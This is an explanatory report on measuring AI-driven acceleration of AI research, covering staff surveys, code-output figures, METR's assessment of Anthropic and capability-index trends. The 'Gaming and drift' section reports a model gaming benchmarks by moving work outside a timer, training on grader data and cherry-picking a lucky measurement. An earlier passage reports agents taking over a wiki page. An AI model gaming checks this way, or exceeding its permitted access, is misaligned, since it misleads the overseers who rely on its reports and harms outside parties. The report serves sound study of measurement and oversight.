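Anthropic published its methods in detail so that other frontier developers could use them, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). A rival could copy the automation index without revealing any research results, but it would have to let a model read its internal documents.

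### Reasons for publishing and withholding

Anthropic released its September measurements days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The company argued that, as the world considers a slowdown, developers should do all they can to narrow the gap between what they and the public know. It chose to measure computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs, which would matter if companies had to prove that they had slowed down.

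In May, Anthropic (2026) said that its new research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would use information from inside the company to study AI's effects and share what it learned with the public. Anthropic's list of questions for the institute included who should be told if recursive self-improvement begins.

OpenAI says it publishes this information because people can't have a meaningful say over advanced AI if they hear only about particular risks, incidents and safeguards, and not about how AI drives research inside the companies. It plans to keep publishing even if no law requires it.

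Both companies also have commercial reasons to publish. In September, OpenAI repeated the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay on its business, as an example of how more capable models make more work worth doing. A high figure can help sell coding agents to other companies, but it can also alarm regulators, so it isn't obvious whether a company would want to overstate or understate it.

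In its blueprint, OpenAI gives security and trade secrets as its reasons for withholding information. Its disclosures have not always been prompt or complete. Fortune (2026) reported that, as OpenAI was publishing its research figures, evidence emerged that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the incident.

Anthropic gave a more specific reason for redacting an outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research, saying it meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It had given the assessor, METR, extensive access but kept the right to remove anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the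 evidence METR had found most informative.

Details that would help the public judge whether a developer's research is accelerating could therefore also help a competitor speed up its own research. Readers can't weigh the missing evidence themselves, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, which left both METR's and Anthropic's researchers uncertain. Anthropic plans to go further by giving evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access its internal risk teams have. They would check figures such as the automation index, which so far rest mainly on Claude's assessment of its own work.

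## Whether usage figures and staff surveys measure faster progress

OpenAI's agent hours and Anthropic's share of AI-written code show that both companies use AI heavily in their research. Whether their models also improve faster as a result is a separate question, and people often run together four quantities when they answer it:

- AI usage is how much work goes through AI systems, such as agent hours, tokens or the share of code that AI writes.
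- Output is how much the staff and their AI systems produce, such as lines of code or experiments per person.
- Labour speedup is how many times faster staff work with AI help than they would without it.
- Progress acceleration is how many times faster models improve, either than in an earlier period or than they would without AI help.

Anthropic published a figure for each of them in the spring of 2026.

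| Quantity | Anthropic's figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI usage | Claude wrote more than 80 percent of merged code | May 2026 |
| Output | 8 times as much merged code per engineer | April–June 2026 |
| Labour speedup | About 4 times, by staff estimate | March 2026 |
| Progress acceleration (compared with no AI help) | Less than 2 times | April 2026 |

### Eight times the code, four times the output

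The code figure counts the lines that Anthropic merged into its codebase per engineer per day. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and reached eight times its old level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another. Including 2025 would raise the baseline and shrink the multiple, because code output was already growing that year.

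Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have lived with the errors, so the fixes didn't save it four years of work.

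The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

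Even a true fourfold gain in productivity would not make models improve four times as fast, because computing power also limits progress. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic combined the poll with its estimate of how much progress depends on researchers' output, and concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of less than two. It added that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold.

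### How much labour speedup would double progress

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt doubts both the fourfold gain and the fortyfold requirement. He complains that Anthropic never defined "productivity uplift" and proposes measuring serial labour acceleration instead. A company's serial labour acceleration is four if it would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and swapping them for staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

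This standard is stricter than asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI. Suppose a researcher spends four days on core analysis that would have taken eight without AI, and one day on a dashboard that would have taken 12. The week's work would have taken 20 days without AI, which suggests a fourfold speedup. But if the dashboard is worth only one day of ordinary work, the researcher has produced nine days' worth of value in five, a speedup of 1.8. Anthropic tried to exclude such extras in its question, but respondents may have counted them anyway.

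To convert labour speedup into progress, Greenblatt uses two steps:

research speedup = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in computing for experiments)^0.45

progress acceleration = 2/3 × research speedup + 1/3

If computing power stays the same, a fourfold labour speedup makes research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Overall progress speeds up less because he estimates that about two thirds of it comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, and faster work by staff doesn't make training runs larger.

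Greenblatt is unsure of the 0.55 exponent and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies his formula to several labour speedups. He trusts the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold, so the last row is a rough extrapolation.

| Labour speedup | Progress with exponent 0.3 | With 0.55 | With 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
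| 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 40 (what Anthropic said a doubling would take) | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

To double progress, staff would have to work about 21 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3, 5.3 times as fast with 0.55 and 3.7 times as fast with 0.7. Greenblatt understands that a similar model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives about eight times. All of these figures are well below 40 times.

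Anthropic and Greenblatt agree that AI was not yet doubling progress, but they disagree about how close it was. On Anthropic's account, a company whose staff work four times as fast would still need a tenfold increase to double its progress, while Greenblatt thinks its progress would already have nearly doubled. He thought a real fourfold speedup so unlikely that learning of one would cut his median forecast for AI that can take over coding from four years to about 1.3.

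Diminishing returns may explain part of the gap. Anthropic assumes that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, while Greenblatt's formula describes only the immediate effect. He also suggests that the poll may mostly capture impressions, in which case Anthropic means only that staff would be answering "forty times" by the time progress doubled. Anthropic has not published the estimate behind its claim, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

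Data on actual progress were also inconclusive. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' scores on its own capability index, one before a chosen date and one after it. Depending on the date, the later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers, but it withheld the details as sensitive. If that is right, the rate of progress roughly doubled or more compared with the earlier period while AI contributed little, so a report that gives an acceleration without saying what it is relative to could badly mislead readers.

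Anthropic also argued that any AI help behind the steeper line must have come from earlier models, so it would not count against Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thinks the opposite follows, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one.

### From lines of code to research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked from the code figure instead of the poll. His conclusions are his own, and some colleagues disagree with them. His simplest model is

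labour speedup = M^β

where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of researchers' time that went to coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, the speedup is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The model assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code.

A more general version uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, which also appeared in the debate over bottlenecks. Here σ describes how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other research work. Kwa adds a second equation because researchers move their time around when coding gets cheaper:

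M = s^σ ÷ (labour speedup)^(σ−1)

where s is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. For each value of σ, the eightfold growth in code then determines both s and the labour speedup.

| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

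The last column barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made them extremely fast at it for them to produce eight times as much code. This leaves them a lot more time for other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain in speed explains the same output. The cancellation is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when code output has grown about 7.4 times, which is close to the eightfold growth here.

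The estimate is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half for simplicity, after asking people what seemed reasonable. His simplest model gives a speedup of 1.9 if the share was 30 percent and 4.3 if it was 70 percent. A developer could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before coding agents arrived.

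Lines of code also vary in value. Kwa refines the model by assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines for the same job. Ten developers in an early METR trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI inflates line counts by a factor of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold growth becomes 4.4-fold and the labour speedup falls to around two.

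Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the growth in code per person, which rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and he has the impression that newer models are not much wordier than older ones. His central estimate for the labour speedup is a factor of about 2.5.

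His model also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way helps research most, but they may write extra code because it has become easy and fun. Kwa saw colleagues at METR redo a project's entire statistical method just for one sanity check. He quotes a colleague who suspects that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value. If so, researchers would produce roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and the labour speedup would be about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess.

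Kwa uses the first step of Greenblatt's method for converting labour into progress, but not the second. He therefore finds that a labour speedup of 3.5 would double the pace of research, while Greenblatt finds that it would take a speedup of 5.3 to double the pace of AI progress as a whole. A legal threshold of "doubled progress" would have to specify whether it referred to research or to AI progress as a whole.

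### Felt and measured speed

The best-known reason to distrust staff estimates is a METR experiment that ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI on. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

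The slowdown reflects models that are now long out of date. METR (2026) began a larger study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the original developers' time by an estimated 18 percent and the new developers' time by 4 percent, which are speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times. Both confidence intervals included no effect.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some of the keenest AI users stayed away. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. Others had agents working on several tasks at once, which made it hard to tell how long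 each one took. METR nevertheless concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that newer models speed developers up materially.

Surveys probably overstate the speedup from AI, while a timed trial that loses the keenest AI users and the tasks best suited to AI tends to understate it. Logs of AI sessions can also mislead. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used such logs to estimate that Claude Code cut the time seven METR staff needed for the tasks they did with it by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The paper treats that estimate as a soft upper bound, since people use coding agents most where they help most.

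METR (2026) then tried to improve the survey method by asking 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, both how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more value they created with it. The median answer on speed was three times, while the medians on three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the difference probably comes from tasks that AI speeds up but that matter little, like the dashboard in the earlier example.

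Even the value estimates may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents were far from a random sample.

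METR's median for speed is fairly close to the fourfold figure from Anthropic's poll. If Anthropic's staff were also thinking mainly of speed, the value of their work could have risen by much less than fourfold. METR recommends that AI companies define the question more carefully, ask about value, and survey managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on individual staff. Managers may give more grounded answers because they already have to decide whether AI tools are worth the money.

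### METR's review of a 16-person survey

Wording can matter even more when a company uses a survey to decide whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. Because the model was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests, the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, separate from the later poll of 130. The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

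METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults with the survey. One was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Estimates of 1 percent and 49 percent would therefore have been recorded as the same answer, although a 49 percent chance would not be reassuring.

METR also thought the survey's framing might have nudged staff towards low answers. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" the relevant danger level, and the heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

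Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with only those five and reported that they had misread the threshold or changed their minds. The other 11 might also have misread it. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct this.

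METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Early warning is meant to cover unreleased models, which have no record of public use, so a flawed staff survey would affect the risk assessment more.

METR also made the broader objection that ruling out full replacement of researchers does not rule out a sharp acceleration, because AI could do all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

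In April, Anthropic reported a similar survey of 18 staff on Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not ask respondents follow-up questions this time, though it suspected they would have lowered the numbers.

### Gaming and drift

A measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it (Goodhart's law). Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines of code they write. If a regulator or investors began to watch that number, managers might start to care about it. A company could raise it by merging generated files and experimental scripts into the main codebase, or lower it by keeping them out.

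Companies could also change the average by changing who contributes code. Anthropic's average code per contributor includes everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. Suppose a company has 500 engineers who each merge eight times as much code as before, and 500 sales staff then use an agent to make one small change each. The average falls from eight times the old level to about four, even though the engineers still produce the same amount of code.

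The direction of any distortion would depend on how the figure was used. A developer selling coding agents gains from reporting a high labour speedup. But if exceeding a threshold triggered safety duties, the developer would gain from reporting a low one, and it could lower the figure simply by asking staff about value instead of speed. Both questions would be defensible, so an outsider might find it hard to call the change dishonest.

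AI systems can distort measurements too. In the test where Claude speeds up code that trains a small model, Anthropic caught Mythos Preview moving the work into a part of the program that the timer did not cover. In another test, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded those results. During ordinary performance work, Mythos Preview reran identical code about 160 times looking for a lucky measurement and recorded an outlier as a new best result. A developer that lets AI systems compile its figures on AI research would need to check for similar behaviour.

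Figures can also drift without anyone trying to influence them. Staff who have used agents for two years may no longer know how long a job takes by hand, and new recruits may never have known. Survey questions also change, and the 2025 and 2026 questions differ too much to give a reliable trend. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for its 2025 staff survey, asked people how much more they got done in the same time and offered bands such as 20 to 40 percent. The 2026 poll asked staff to estimate their output as a multiple of what they would have produced without any AI.

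### Measures that hold up better

Trends within one company are more reliable than single figures or comparisons between companies, as long as the definitions stay fixed. If staff always overstate their speedup by a factor of two, a rise in their answers from 2 to 4 still means the real speedup doubled. A new model could change how much they overstate, though, because people may judge the model by the tasks it helps with most. A company could check for this by asking the same people again a few months later.

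Controlled trials are the best way to measure labour speedup. Giving everyone the same task stops participants from holding back the tasks they most want to do with AI, and comparing an older model with a newer one means nobody has to work without AI. METR has also suggested randomly taking away some people's AI access for a month to test how much they would really pay to keep it. A frontier developer could do something similar with a few teams and see how far their research fell behind. This would be expensive, and the more the company relied on AI, the less willing it would be to run the trial.

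Some claims that seem convincing inside a company prove overstated when someone checks them. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had written.

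Outside checking helps protect against a company's own interest in the answer. The missing response in the 16-person survey became known because Anthropic shared unpublished details with METR. Greenblatt would go further and have a third party run the interviews and surveys at every company, which would also make the results easier to compare. The checker needs independence as well as access. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review, but it could have vetoed the review altogether.

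None of these methods directly measures whether progress is speeding up. To measure that, a developer needs to track how fast its models are improving, for example with a capability index or compute efficiency. Anthropic uses its index mainly to rule out acceleration, reasoning that if its models are improving no faster than before, AI can't be speeding up their development much. This reasoning can fail if progress would have slowed without AI, for instance because new ideas were getting harder to find.

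If the index does rise faster, trials and outside interviews can help establish whether AI is the cause. Usage figures are weaker evidence of this, but a company can collect them continuously with little effort, so a sudden jump in agent hours is a good reason to run the trials and interviews early.

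## Whether inside data shows acceleration before public data does

Internal reporting works as an early warning only if it shows faster progress well before released models do. How much warning it gives depends on how long a company uses a model before releasing it, how often the company reports, and how many models a reader needs to see before the trend is clear.

### A timeline for a fictional company

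*This example is invented, including its dates and figures.* Company Z's models have been gaining 15 points a year on a capability index. On 1 January its agents take over most of its experiments and its research doubles in speed. The example assumes, for simplicity, that the models then gain 30 points a year. The first model built at the new pace enters internal use on 10 April and goes on sale on 10 July. Two more models follow at three-month intervals. On the last day of each quarter the company reports how its researchers use AI and how its internal models score.

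| Date | News from the quarterly report | News from the release |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | AI does far more of the research | |
| 30 June | First model is 4 points above the old trend | |
| 10 July | | First model is 4 points above the old trend |
| 30 September | Second model is 8 points above | |
| 10 October | | Second model is 8 points above |
| 31 December | Third model is 12 points above | |
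| 10 January | | Third model is 12 points above |

Suppose models normally land within four points of the trend. The first score could come from luck, or from a single breakthrough after which the company went back to its old pace. A single breakthrough would put all three models 4 points above the trend, instead of 4, 8 and 12, so a careful reader would probably wait for the third model.

On scores alone, the quarterly reports are only ten days ahead of the releases. Company Z's models enter internal use just after a report has gone out, so most of the three-month head start passes before the next one. On average, a quarterly schedule uses up half of a three-month head start. If the gap between internal use and announcement were six weeks, as with Claude Mythos Preview, the announcement would come before the next quarterly report more than half the time. Under Charnock and colleagues' rule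 that a significant change should trigger an extra report, Company Z would publish the first score in April and the third in October, three months ahead of the releases.

The figures on how researchers work change much earlier, in the March report, more than three months before the first release and nine months before the third. But they are the weakest evidence, because a company can hand over much of its research to its models, as the fictional Company X did, without those models improving any faster.

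### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, comes closest to testing what inside data adds. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, reports that four METR researchers led the assessment and that the team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models; data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute; its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research; and forecasts for a future model.

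Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team also saw data on headcount and AI usage and held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. The researchers had to request each item, and Anthropic turned down a few requests. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

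The main public measure used was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on AECI. Since then they have gained about 29 a year, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic would now need about 11 months to make what used to be a year's progress if the true figure is 1.1, and about four months if it is 2.9.

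When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison misleading. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger.

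Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The conclusion covers tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result, and they were less sure about open-ended work. The conclusion rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

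Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That figure fairly summarizes the central estimate, but alone it doesn't show that 1.3 times as quickly was also plausible.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. As 박정환 explains, Anthropic can measure its past and present rates of progress, but people can only guess how fast it would be progressing now without AI.

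On the index, Anthropic's models gain 14 more points a year than they used to. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that increase, or about 11 points, the models would gain about 18 points a year without it. By this rough estimate, progress would be 1.9 times as fast as in the past but only 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI.

The 80 percent figure also applies only to the pace in October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. So AI's share of all the extra progress since October 2025 is probably below 80 percent.

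METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. The interviews gave mixed evidence on the other possible causes. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

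In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similar number from the opposite direction. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She started from a doubling of overall progress and worked back to how much faster staff would have to be:

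1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. If labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, the labour speedup has to be roughly the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so staff need a growing speedup to keep the new pace. After several months, Cotra guesses, they would need about tenfold.

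The two figures agree well, but both are very uncertain, and Cotra's could be much higher or lower. The last step matters for reporting because a labour speedup that stays at a factor of four would not keep progress accelerated forever. METR therefore cares less about the size of the speedup than about whether it is growing faster, and a company that published staff estimates would have to repeat the survey often to show whether it is.

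Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent figure. METR's finding on training compute does not show how the compute used for experiments changed. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the speed of research, but doubling labour alone raises it only about 1.46-fold. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent.

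Part of this dispute is about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic added the chips only because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, then it would have added fewer without AI, and some of the chips' effect should be credited to AI. But separating the effect of computing from that of AI matters for policy, because a government can limit research computing more easily than researchers' use of AI. Anthropic could help resolve the dispute by publishing how its computing for experiments has grown. METR's contract included a check on how the company allocates its computing power, but Anthropic removed that check partway through the project.

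### What outsiders found in published scores

Outsiders can detect an acceleration without inside access, as Epoch AI did with the one in 2024. It found that the best score on its public index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dated the change to April 2024, about when developers began to focus more on reinforcement learning and on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

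The analysis used scores up to December 2025, 20 months after the estimated break. An observer might have noticed the break sooner, but not in April 2024, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until that September. Individual scores are also imprecise. GPT-4's score of 125.8, for instance, has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, an 18-point range that is wider than the typical yearly gain in the best public score after the break.

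Even with hindsight, the size of the 2024 acceleration is hard to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 in three of four measures. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. But several other curves also fitted individual measures well, so the researchers could not give a precise growth rate.

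*METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of METR's public data, found the same change in the length of tasks models can complete. For models released in 2024 and 2025, this length doubled about every 3.5 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven. Because the change could come from METR's choice of tasks, which are all coding tasks, the analysis also compared the result with Epoch AI's index, which showed a similar change in early 2024.

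Public data did not clearly show a second acceleration across the industry in 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's November doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is based on tests of public models. This is almost the same as in the earlier analysis, but the two analyses used different sets of tasks, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. These capabilities are also getting harder to measure, as the rest of the report's title states.

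The evidence on Anthropic alone was less clear because of Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the model's system card, puts Mythos Preview's AECI score at about 161, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Anthropic's models had previously taken about six months to gain that much.

Anthropic's two estimates of the change in slope differed widely because it placed the break at different points. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as steep, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year with the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

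In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked beyond benchmarks that spring to AI companies' revenue and the price of computing power. That price might rise if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. But revenue growth could slow once Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. Mythos Preview's score was only one data point, and it might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat.

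### What inside access added

The central estimate hardly changed between April and November. Anthropic's calculation with a break at Opus 4.5 had given 28.8 points a year, and METR's gave 29. But the evidence for the estimate was weaker in April, when both of Anthropic's estimates depended heavily on a single model.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that public models alone could still suggest a single step up at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. Scores for unreleased internal models made that hard to believe because they kept rising at the faster rate. Those scores also raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9. METR could place the internal models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees got access.

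The internal scores could also reflect a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the model, raises the figure to 1.69. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before in much of 2026 and has only recently doubled the earlier pace, but says the whole pattern could be noise.

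Inside access helped less with dating the change. In a post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 also appears in the ordinary public index. OpenAI's models had a similar speedup in 2024, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled. Each company seems to have sped up once, Anthropic later than OpenAI. The industry's best score has not sped up twice, which would have made progress about four times as fast as it was originally.

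nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's acceleration was just the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year after OpenAI's. Few people credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents of that time were poor. METR's view that other factors mattered a lot in late 2025 is partly consistent with this. But METR also thinks AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, and much of its evidence for that is not public.

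Later scores should help to tell these explanations apart. A new training method would probably steepen the line of progress once, and the line would then stay straight. If AI were speeding up research more with each generation, the line should keep getting steeper. Hiring more staff or using more computing power for experiments could also steepen it, so a company would need to report those too.

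On 4 December, Anthropic published scores for three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) gives the best internal score as 186.3, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. At 29 points a year, that gap is about twelve weeks of progress.

According to a reply to Lifland's post, the new score is on trend, because the pace between two recent public models would have led to a score of about 185 by mid-November. The internal model therefore gives no sign of a further acceleration, although one model over a few months can't rule it out. This is useful for the public to know, and without the internal score they would have had to wait for a release to learn it.

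Inside access helped more with identifying the cause of Mythos Preview's jump. Some outsiders had suspected that it came from much more training compute, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* repeats a guess that the model took about 10^27 arithmetic operations to train. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26, and often far less. Mythos Preview may be an exception. But METR could look at the company's training compute directly, while outsiders' guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

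The assessment also changed the minds of people who follow the subject closely. Cotra called it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because an Anthropic system card six weeks earlier had estimated at least 1.5 times. The company's public documents had therefore given some warning, but many informed readers did not fully believe it until outsiders had looked at the internal data.

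However, METR's assessment came late for a warning, about thirteen months after the estimated break and seven months after the Mythos Preview system card. This was largely because METR began work only in August, so the delay doesn't show that the data were inconclusive before November. Anthropic could have published its internal models' scores as they became available. A regular report could include such scores with little effort, and outside evaluators could then concentrate on causes, which take longer to study.

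Even with its access, METR could not answer every question. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that is a forecast. The assessment covered only one company, so it could not show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had also sped up.

### False alarms and missed alarms

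Mythos Preview shows how easily a single model can mislead in both directions. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered a scenario in which the model's jump marked a lasting new pace, with the length of tasks that models can complete doubling every month. By the end of 2026, models would have handled tasks that take a person about 11,000 hours, more than five years of work. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models reached 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The paper had called the scenario unlikely and the jump probably an outlier, but a government that acted on the steepest projection would have prepared for growth that didn't happen.

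In April, nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, whose score was in line with the earlier trend. This was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seemed, because Mythos Preview had had little time to help build Opus 4.7. By November it seemed likely that Anthropic had accelerated after all, though by much less than the steepest estimate.

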